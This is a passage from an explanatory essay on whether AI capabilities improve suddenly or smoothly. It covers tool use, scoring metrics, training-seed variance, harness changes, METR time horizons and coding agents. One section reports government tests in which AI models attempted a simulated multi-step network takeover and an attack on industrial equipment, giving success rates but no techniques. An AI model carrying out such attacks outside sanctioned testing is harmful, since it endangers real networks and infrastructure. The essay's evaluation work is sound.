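Higher unaided ability reduces the gain from a tool. As a model improves, *q* and *B* both tend to rise, so the gain, *q*(*T* − *B*), can rise or fall. In the code-search experiment, the rise in *B* had the larger effect. A tool can produce a late and sudden gain only if the task stays nearly impossible without it while the orchestrator learns to use it. Arithmetic on very large numbers meets this condition, as does any question about events after the model's training.

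### The missing gear

In the general argument for jumps, an AI system is like a machine that is missing one gear. The other parts may be excellent, but the machine doesn't work until someone adds that gear. Search engines, databases, code runners and specialised scientific programs are already powerful. On this view, an orchestrator that acquired the last skill it needed to use them would gain the benefit of all of them together, including decades of work by people who were not trying to improve AI.

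The argument is right about the size of the gain. Suppose the rent assistant can frame requests and use answers 95% of the time but recognises the right moment only 5% of the time. Its task success is 23% if failed calls do no harm. Raising recognition to 95% takes task success to 84%. But as with any lagging component, the gain comes only as fast as the last skill improves. If recognition takes two years to develop, the gain is spread over two years, and task success jumps only if recognition itself appears suddenly.

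Paul Christiano gave reasons to doubt abrupt jumps in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that for most things people want to build, a slightly worse version, which might be slower, more expensive or less reliable, is easier to build. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as useful, someone will probably make it first. He considered nuclear weapons the best counterexample, and pointed to special reasons for that jump, such as the gap in energy between chemical and nuclear reactions.

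The history of tool use mostly supports him. *Toolformer* was a weaker version of later tool-using agents. Schick and colleagues allowed it only one call per question, and it could not feed one tool's output into another or rewrite an unsuccessful search. Tool use still more than doubled its scores on arithmetic problems. Intermediate versions can be useful even when the orchestrator lacks a skill entirely, because a person can supply it. A user who knows that a question needs the code runner can tell the assistant to use it, and so get much of the benefit before the assistant can recognise such questions itself.

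His reply is weaker when the slightly worse version is much less useful. If failed calls lose the task, an orchestrator with a *q* of 15% is worse than one with no tool at all, so nobody would sell it and few people would notice it. A laboratory would have records of the intermediate versions, but nobody else would have had time to adapt. When users first get the system, it may already be well past the point where the tool starts to help.

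The reply also assumes that people have kept trying to get models to use the tool. A developer who gave up on a tool two years ago may not know that the latest model can use it. If nobody is testing the combination, nobody builds the intermediate versions. The two settings in *Toolformer* and the two planning modes in *OptAgent* show how much a model's use of tools can change without any change in the model. Such gains are limited to what the model could already do, but that could be a lot if nobody has tested the combination for a long time.

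AI Impacts considered a related argument, which it called "uneven skills", in its review of reasons to expect a discontinuity. To replace a person at a task, a machine must be good enough at everything the task requires, so by the time its weakest ability is good enough, its others may be far better than a person's. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to drive everywhere, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles. None of the arguments in the review convinced AI Impacts that a large discontinuity was likely, though it regarded the question as open.

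An orchestrator's uneven skills can also cause a sudden gain if developers leave a tool unused until all the skills are good. Developers can avoid this by regularly retesting tools that earlier models could not use.

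## Are apparent jumps produced by the way success is scored?

Many reported jumps come from tests that give no credit for nearly right answers. The researchers who built BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, observed in 2022 that tasks with sudden breakthroughs often had several steps or brittle metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that the jumps disappeared when the BIG-bench researchers switched to smoother metrics that allowed partial credit. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues turned this observation into a general explanation of emergent abilities and tested its predictions.

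### From token accuracy to exact match

The explanation starts with the model's loss on each token of the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that this loss falls smoothly as models grow, for example as

loss = (N / c)^α,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and *α* is negative. The model then chooses the right token with probability p = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly too. If an answer has *L* tokens and errors are independent, the chance of getting all of it right is

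p^L = e^(−L × loss).

Exact match, an all-or-nothing metric, measures the chance that every token in an answer is correct. Token edit distance, a partial-credit metric, counts the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the answer. For an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, the average edit distance is about L × (1 − p), so it changes almost linearly with token accuracy.

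The table shows the difference for a made-up family of models whose loss per token is 1 at 1 billion parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens in a five-token answer | Five-token answers fully right | Twenty-token answers fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 37% | 3.2 | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 10 billion | 61% | 2.0 | 8% | 0.005% |
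| 100 billion | 78% | 1.1 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 1 trillion | 88% | 0.6 | 54% | 8% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout, but anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that models up to 100 billion parameters can't do the task and that the next model suddenly can.

Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps even though the answers are short. The usual score gives a model full marks for a question if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and no marks otherwise. On a question with four options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 24% to 26% may go from no marks to full marks. The Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, would hardly change.

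Small test sets make both effects worse. A model that answers 0.5% of questions correctly will score zero on 61% of tests with 100 questions, and an observer may conclude that it lacks the ability. With 10,000 questions, it would get about 50 right. One BIG-bench task that Wei and colleagues classified as emergent had only 32 questions, so each answer was worth about three percentage points.

### Three tests of the explanation

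Schaeffer and colleagues first asked four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores on answers of four or five digits rose suddenly with model size, but the same outputs improved steadily when scored by token edit distance. When the researchers added more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, and exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

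Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at where other researchers had reported jumps. BIG-bench used 39 preferred metrics, and by an automatic measure of suddenness, jumps appeared under at most five of them. In a list of emergent abilities that a researcher had compiled by hand, jumps appeared under only four, and two metrics, exact match and the multiple-choice score, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Schaeffer and colleagues also took some multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps and rescored the outputs with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

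In the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters and digits showed similar jumps when the researchers counted a success only if the network got every image in a group right.

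The image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones look like products of the analysis. They also say that BIG-bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few would probably show a sudden rise by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, although their figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000.

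Berti and colleagues dispute several parts of this evidence. They argue that edit distance is a strange way to score arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 is only one token away from the right answer but wrong by 7,000. They also consider the automatic measure too strict. It divides the range of scores by the typical step between neighbouring models, and Berti and colleagues put the cutoff for a jump at 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5.

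Both objections seem fair. The 92% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-bench tasks used those two metrics, because a metric that most tasks use will appear in most reported jumps.

Berti and colleagues also object that the larger arithmetic test looks smooth only because its chart has a logarithmic vertical axis. Accuracy on the longer answers still rose from below 10% to nearly 100% between the two largest models. Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny this large improvement. They claim that the smaller models scored above zero and that the rise followed a predictable curve. The number of models is a bigger weakness in their case. They tested four sizes, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, which is too few to establish either a smooth curve or a sudden one.

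### What scoring leaves unexplained

The seemingly abrupt rise in three-digit addition scores described earlier (1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion) allows a rough check of the formula. The calculation is illustrative and does not come from a published study.

If the chance of a fully correct answer is e^(−loss), with loss now measured over the whole answer, the three scores correspond to losses of about 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. A power law through the first two points predicts a score of about 70% for the largest model, though rounding in the two small scores means the prediction could be anywhere from 60% to 83%. The actual score of 80% is within that range, so a smooth curve can account for the apparent jump, which is good evidence for Schaeffer and colleagues' argument.

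But the loss on addition had to fall about twentyfold while the models grew only 29-fold. Arora and Goyal use an estimate that excess loss on general text only halves with each tenfold increase in scale. At that rate, the same improvement would have needed a model more than 20,000 times as large. The metric explains why the curve starts flat and then climbs, but not why these models improved so much faster at addition than at predicting text.

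Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured LaMDA's loss on three BIG-bench tasks that require a written answer. The loss fell with size even among models that got almost everything wrong, so the models were improving in ways the usual scores didn't reflect. But the loss also began to fall faster at about the size where the scores began to rise, so some of the change was in the models.

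### Which score measures the capability?

The formula e^(−L × loss) is the same as the one for a long chain of steps, with tokens in place of steps and loss in place of the error rate. People who expect jumps and people who call them a mirage are therefore using the same mathematics, but they disagree about which quantity is the capability. If it is *p*, the accuracy of one step, then the capability improved smoothly and the metric produced the jump, but if it is pⁿ, the chance of finishing the task, then what the system can do did jump.

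The formula produces a less sudden rise than it might seem to, whichever side uses it. In the table above, the column for 20-token answers is the five-token column moved down two rows, because a longer answer, like a longer chain, only delays the rise. Going from 10% to 90% always takes about 4.5 tenfold increases in size. An all-or-nothing metric by itself produces a long flat stretch followed by a fairly slow climb on the logarithmic axis that these studies use. Anything close to an abrupt jump also requires small test sets, large gaps between models, or a loss that falls unusually fast.

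The right measure of success depends on how the result will be used. Suppose a company asks an AI system to move its payroll to new software in 200 steps, with nobody checking the work, and any single mistake leaves employees with the wrong pay. The right measure is whether the system gets all 200 steps right. If the company instead asks for a translation of a 200-sentence manual that an editor will revise, partial credit makes more sense, because every correct sentence saves the editor some work.

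| Accuracy per step or sentence | Sentences the editor must correct | Payroll moves without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | almost 0% |
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

Between the first two rows, the editor's corrections fall by half while the payroll score stays near zero, so a laboratory that tracked only full completion would see almost no progress. Between the last two rows, the partial-credit score rises only from 99% to 99.9%, while the payroll system goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. If the laboratory tracked only partial credit, it would probably conclude that the system had stopped improving.

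An average partial-credit score also doesn't show whether errors are clustered. If all the mistakes fall in a few payroll runs, most runs will be perfect.

Partial credit makes sense only if the parts are useful and people can find the mistakes. An editor who reads every sentence will notice the bad ones. Someone who receives a table of 200 figures with two unmarked errors may have to check the whole table, which could take as long as making it. The system becomes useful to that person only when errors are rare enough that checking is unnecessary, so there is still a threshold even though the output consists of separate parts. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric depends on human preferences, and knew of no studies of whether people's judgements have such thresholds.

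The most ambitious uses of composite systems resemble the payroll job, because their purpose is to finish work without supervision. Such a system still becomes useful suddenly even if the jump disappears when its output is scored by edit distance, though the disappearance does show that nothing sudden need have happened inside the model.

### Do single models improve smoothly?

Both sides of this argument have so far assumed that the accuracy of a single step improves smoothly. If a model can acquire a skill abruptly, a composite system that depends on that skill may also improve abruptly, for reasons unrelated to scoring or to how its parts combine.

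Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022. They scored models on three BIG-bench tasks that require a written answer, using every metric BIG-bench provided for those tasks, including BLEU and ROUGE, which reward partial overlap with a reference text. The jump appeared under every metric. They left out two other tasks, including one in which the model unscrambles a word, because exact match was the only sensible metric for them.

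This check is weaker than it looks because some metrics that give partial credit are far from linear. BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four words and multiplies the results, so an answer that shares no four-word run with the reference scores zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that even a perfect three-word answer therefore scores zero. In their simulations, ROUGE and BLEU scores fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

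The multiple-choice tasks support Wei and colleagues better, since they have no long answers in which errors could accumulate. Two of these researchers also reviewed 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They found jumps in 67 and smooth improvement in 58, and most of the rest were flat or too noisy to classify. If long answers were the main cause of jumps, one would expect many in arithmetic, but arithmetic and mathematics tasks had relatively few.

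Researchers don't always agree on what counts as a jump, though. One BIG-bench task tests knowledge of the periodic table. It counts as a strong breakthrough on the BIG-bench researchers' measure, and Schaeffer and colleagues use it as an example of a published emergent ability, but Wei and colleagues list it among the tasks that improve smoothly.

### A tipping point in loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of more than 30 models on 12 datasets. The models had 300 million to 32 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of the datasets, such as reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, performance improved from the start as the pre-training loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the size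 of the model. Two of these four contained exam questions, one in English (MMLU) and one in Chinese (C-Eval), and the other two contained mathematical word problems.

The researchers then rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The probability of the right option stayed flat until the same loss as before, then started to rise. The Brier score improved earlier, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues, but the researchers argue that this early improvement did not reflect a gain in ability.

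If each of four options is right equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so improving from 1.5 to 0.75 only reflects less unjustified confidence. By this standard, the researchers say, only the largest LaMDA model had beaten random guessing on the four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. They had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores, but even if they guessed wrong, a continuous metric can improve smoothly while measuring something other than the ability in question.

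Wei and colleagues had seen signs of this in LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks, the average probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together as the models grew, then diverged at about the size where accuracy rose. A model that is learning what answers look like in general will get better at predicting both right and wrong options.

Performance was flat up to the tipping point and then climbed gradually, so this was not a jump in the strict sense. The researchers also didn't apply continuous metrics to the mathematical problems, where exact-match scoring could well explain the flat stretch. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their own text and tokens, since losses on different training data aren't comparable. Later work also weakened the link between loss and ability. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well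 but differed greatly in what they could do.

### The same model trained many times

Most of these early studies trained one model at each size, because training is expensive, so their charts couldn't separate the effect of size from luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

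At many sizes the models formed two clusters, one succeeding on most of the long sums and the other failing on nearly all of them. As size increased, the share of models in the successful cluster and their average accuracy grew gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who followed one seed across the sizes could see a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on which cluster each model happened to fall into.

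Suppose the chance that a model learns a skill is 50% at one size and 70% at the next, and a developer trains one model of each size. There is a 35% chance that the skill will seem to appear suddenly between them, and a 15% chance that the smaller model will have it and the larger one won't. In the other half of cases, both models have the skill or neither does. Across many developers, the share of models with the skill would rise by only 20 percentage points from the smaller size to the larger.

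Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two clusters of models. They replaced it with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the clusters remained. This result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that jumps come from the metric.

One change was abrupt even across hundreds of seeds. Models with one or two layers essentially never learned to add the longer numbers. At three layers, a cluster of successful models appeared, already well separated from the failures. The researchers interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Most models succeeded only at much larger sizes, so someone who trained a single model at each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

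Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of two trained Qwen models with random values. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10%, they split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored at about the level of guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model already reached that level at 10%. The model's loss on the answers also split into two clusters.

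A score near zero on a test with four options means that the model isn't giving valid answers. The clusters differed mainly in whether a model had relearned the multiple-choice format. In a composite system, a model similarly has to answer in the form that the next component expects. It could contain a great deal of knowledge and contribute nothing until it learned that format, as with an orchestrator that can't yet write a valid tool call.

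The main uncertainty is whether large models behave this way. If nearly every training run of a frontier model acquires a given skill, luck no longer matters for that skill, although it may still matter for harder ones.

### Why a skill might arrive suddenly

Some skills require a model to pick out a few particular tokens from a long text. Transformers do this through attention, which determines which earlier tokens the model uses when it predicts the next one. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues argue that picking out so few tokens is difficult to learn gradually, which could explain why some capabilities appear abruptly.

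One study used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved many copies during training. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared once in the text. Every run of the two largest sizes learned it, while some runs of the smaller sizes never did. Larger models also tended to learn it earlier. In the run the study shows in detail, the probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000. Because the measure was a probability, an all-or-nothing score can't have caused the rise.

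To test whether attention was responsible, Baherwani and colleagues took a copy of a model saved just before the rise and replaced the attention patterns of 16 attention heads, the units that each detect one kind of pattern, with those from a copy saved just after. They left the rest of the earlier model unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model already had nearly everything else it needed. No single head was enough, because repeating a sequence required one head that attended to the previous token and another that found what to copy.

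The researchers examined the difficulty more precisely in an artificial task. Each of 16 output bits depended on whether three particular input bits added up to an odd number, and the model had to discover which three. The loss on an output bit typically stayed flat for a long time, then dropped suddenly as the attention heads found the right input bits. When the researchers biased attention towards those bits from the start, the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In another artificial task, longer inputs lengthened the flat stretch. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps unless the researchers supplied the pattern.

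This is another case of the missing gear, within a single network, and here the gear itself appears suddenly. The experiment also gives a reason for the suddenness, since partial progress towards the right pattern brings little reward. But the Pythia models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the skills were elementary. The rises were also sudden over the course of training, whereas the step at which a skill appeared moved gradually earlier, on average, as models grew. That is consistent with the gradual shift in probability that Zhao and colleagues found.

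Other evidence suggests that models can acquire factual knowledge in a similar way. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the share of biographies was below a certain threshold, a model memorised almost none of them, even after it had seen each fact thousands of times. The experiments also found a threshold in model size. Both thresholds also appeared in the loss, so they didn't depend on an all-or-nothing metric.

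### Smooth averages over thousands of models

However, Berti and colleagues report a 2025 study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transitions in public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the 12 benchmarks showed the flat line and sudden rise that Wei and colleagues had described. The curves were continuous, with dips and waves. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. Scores on three of the harder benchmarks declined above 84 billion.

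The study usefully corrects an argument that had rested on a handful of famous models. But its method would tend to smooth away jumps like those Zhao and colleagues and Baherwani and colleagues observed. If thousands of models from different developers each acquire a skill suddenly but at different sizes, the average will rise gradually, as it can when the tasks in a test suite go from failed to solved at different times. The results are good evidence that the field's average scores don't jump with size, but they don't show much about whether an individual model learns a particular skill suddenly.

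The same reasoning could explain why a model's overall loss falls smoothly. Schaeffer et al. and Baherwani et al. both discuss the idea that predicting text consists of a great many separate skills, and that a model may learn each one abruptly and at a different time.

A component's overall score can therefore improve smoothly even if the particular ability the system needs does not. The rent assistant's language model might get a few more reading questions right with every release, but learn to match a figure to the correct row and column of a long table within a small part of one training run. If table reading was the step limiting the assistant's success, task success would jump with the resulting release. The average reading score would not have predicted the jump, and neither multiplication across steps nor an all-or-nothing metric would have caused it.

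## What have tests of long tasks and coding agents shown since 2025?

Testers can score a long task by how far an agent gets or by whether it finishes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published both scores for the same exercise in 2026. One model got moderately further than another, which never finished, and completed the task nearly a third of the time.

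### A 32-step exercise scored two ways

The exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, completed 22 on average and reached the end in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of the same model reached the end in 6 of 10.

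With partial credit, the score rose from 50% to 69% between the first two models. The all-or-nothing score rose from zero to 30% between the same models, and then to 60% with a later version of the second model. In 3 of 10 attempts, that version also finished a second exercise that the earlier version had never finished.

With so few attempts, luck could account for some of this. If Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview were equally good, and three successes fell at random among their 20 attempts, Mythos Preview would get all three about one time in ten. Chance could also easily explain the difference between 3 and 6 successes, but almost certainly not the difference between none and 6.

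The networks were also easier targets than many real ones, because they had no active defenders and the agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the models were still making progress as they approached that limit. An agent that never finished might have done so with a higher limit, so the size of the jump depends partly on the limit AISI chose.

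### What equally hard steps would predict

The formula for a chain of steps gives a rough check on these results. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent that finished 30% of the time would need a step accuracy of 96.3%. If it stopped at its first failure, it would complete about 18 steps on average, counting the finished attempts, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. (This calculation and the others under this heading are illustrative and do not come from AISI.)

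The difference is in the unfinished attempts. The three finished attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 completed steps, so the other seven averaged about 18 each. If all steps were equally hard, that average would be about 12.

A few hard steps late in the exercise could explain this. Suppose 30 of the steps always succeed, while the 16th and 24th each succeed 55% of the time. An agent would then finish 30% of its attempts and complete 22 steps on average, as Mythos Preview did. If Opus 4.6 faced the same two hard steps, its average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 11% on each, and it would finish only about 1% of its attempts.

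In this example, the agent became five times as likely to get past each obstacle, so the all-or-nothing metric doesn't exaggerate the improvement. The average number of steps completed reflects little of that gain because both models could already do the easy steps.

The steps could still be equally hard. If they are, an average of 22 steps would imply 97.6% accuracy per step and a completion rate of 46%. An agent with that completion rate would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply a completion rate of 22% and about a 9% chance of finishing none of ten attempts. The error rate per step would still have fallen from 4.7% to 2.4% in two months, much faster than halving every four or seven months.

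The formula also assumes that an agent gets one chance at each step, but these agents could retry until they ran out of tokens. An unfinished attempt may therefore mean that the agent got stuck, not that it made a fatal mistake. AISI reports that this happened in the second exercise, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts, so its failure is little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself.

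Over a full year, the improvement looks less sudden. AISI also sets challenges that each test a specific skill, and no model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. By comparison, if errors halve every four months, task success under the chain formula rises from 10% to about 75% in a year.

### The same model in two harnesses

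A change of harness can produce a larger jump than a new model. ARC-AGI-3, made by the non-profit ARC Prize, is a set of simple turn-based games in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal itself. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

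ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter version so the model can continue working.

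The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the table compares the harnesses at each setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The second harness added 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Extra reasoning generally helped in the standard harness but made almost no difference in the second. Apparently the model could already work out the games and mainly needed to remember what it had worked out.

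OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and, once the transcript exceeded 175,000 characters, also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn, and it gradually lost the record of what it had tried. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted older messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

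OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the official score suggested, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the same conclusion. The two results also suggest that a harness helps a stronger model more, just as a tool helps an orchestrator more if it can use the tool properly. With better memory, Sol still fell well short of solving the games, while Astra came close. The comparison is loose because OpenAI used the public games and ARC Prize used a set that it keeps mostly private.

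As in the million-step puzzle, the jump came from a new harness rather than from gradual improvement in several components. Anyone who tested Astra only in the standard harness would have badly underestimated what it could do in a product with better memory.

The model also mattered a great deal. OpenAI gives official scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. Astra's 62.7% followed in September. ARC Prize found a nearly binary pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. Because of this pattern, a small improvement in working out a game's rules could turn a very low score on that game into a very high one.

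### Coding agents at the end of 2025

The best-known claim of a sudden change in a composite system concerns coding agents, which combine a language model with a harness that can read files, edit them and run programs. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, told an interviewer that AI agents "just don't work". He expected the problems to take about a decade to fix. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that in November he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left the rest to agents, and that in December the proportions were reversed.

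Karpathy thought coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". In a February post that Willison (2026) quoted, he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and stressed that the change had not been gradual. He also acknowledged "a number of asterisks".

Other programmers gave similar accounts, though not all described such a complete change. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) described coding agents as moving from "often-work to mostly-work". In his account, they were already useful but had needed too much correction for everyday use. Willison also collected first-hand reports. The writer Paul Ford found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had always been helpful but suddenly got much better in November. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of coding agents, considered Opus 4.5 an order of magnitude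 better than models released only months earlier.

Some users noticed no such change. One programmer gave Opus 4.5 a detailed specification and a step-by-step plan for a note-taking app, then tried letting it make its own decisions, and found almost no improvement since August. Another, who worked on a million-line codebase, replied that Opus 4.5 had made agents worth using for most changes to the code. For example, it converted about 2,000 lines of tests to a new framework. The previous model, Sonnet 4.5, had also done this, but made more mistakes along the way and left more bugs.

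The second account is more informative because it compares two models on the same job. It describes an improvement to something that already partly worked, which led the user to change habits. The two programmers may also disagree because their tasks differed. Existing code specifies exactly what a conversion must preserve, while an agent building an app from a description has to make many design decisions itself.

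### What the measurements recorded

If agents improved abruptly in late 2025, measurements from those months might show it. The table gives the 50% time horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks than METR's earlier estimates. The last column gives the research organisation Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability.

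| Model | Release | 50% time horizon, in minutes | Uncertainty range, in minutes | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 | 141.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 | 150.0 |

The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 is the smallest proportional increase in the table. Opus 4.5 came 109 days after GPT-5, and its horizon was 1.5 times as long. At that rate, horizons would double about every six months. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At the 89-day rate, the horizon would have more than doubled between the two models.

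The choice of tasks affects this comparison. On METR's older set, the horizon slightly more than doubled, from 138 minutes for GPT-5 to 289 for Opus 4.5. That is close to the older set's trend since 2024 of one doubling every 109 days. Progress in November wasn't unusual on either set. METR described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released that month, as an "on-trend improvement".

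A later correction makes the step look smaller still, if anything. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake in the curve fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The mistake affected the strongest models most, so the correction probably lowered Opus 4.5's horizon more than GPT-5's.

The larger jump came in February 2026 with Opus 4.6. Its corrected 50% horizon was 11 hours and 59 minutes, more than twice the uncorrected figure for Opus 4.5 from less than three months earlier. But when METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, the horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Leaving out those tasks changed most models' results by only 5 to 10%.

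A handful of tasks caused most of this difference. Opus 4.5 had scored below 100% on six of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 did much better on five of them. Its success rate rose from 0% to 100% on a task that involves training a small chat model. On the other four, the rate rose from 0% to 83%, from 25% to 100%, from 25% to 86% and from 50% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply very good at problems that involve optimising something.

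These five tasks show how a single release can turn failure on a task into reliable success, and how a few such changes can make the average jump when a test contains few long tasks. For Opus 4.6, other reasonable ways of fitting the curve also gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

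METR's results can't rule out a jump in November. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the uncertainty ranges are too wide to show trends over a few months. It notes that the ranges for GPT-4 and the much later Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although users could easily tell which model was better. By the same reasoning, Opus 4.5 could have been much better than GPT-5 or no better.

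Epoch's index has narrower ranges but covers much more than coding. The highest score rose at almost twice the usual pace, from 150.3 in early October to 155.1 on 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro. But the October score was about two points below the straight line that Epoch AI fitted to progress since September 2024, and the rise brought it almost exactly onto that line. Opus 4.5, the model that programmers praised most, scored no higher than GPT-5. An improvement limited to long coding sessions might hardly affect such a broad index.

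Two coding benchmarks show different amounts of progress. In scores that Willison collected in November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beat September's Sonnet 4.5 by 0.7 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair (77.9% to 77.2%), and by 15.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work (58.1% to 42.8%). A programmer who followed only the first test would have seen almost no progress. However, the Codex-Max scores come from OpenAI, and the comparison is between different companies' models.

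The clearest break in the measurements came in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, including its own index and METR's horizons. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. The arrival of reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024 on the index and October 2024 on METR's horizons.

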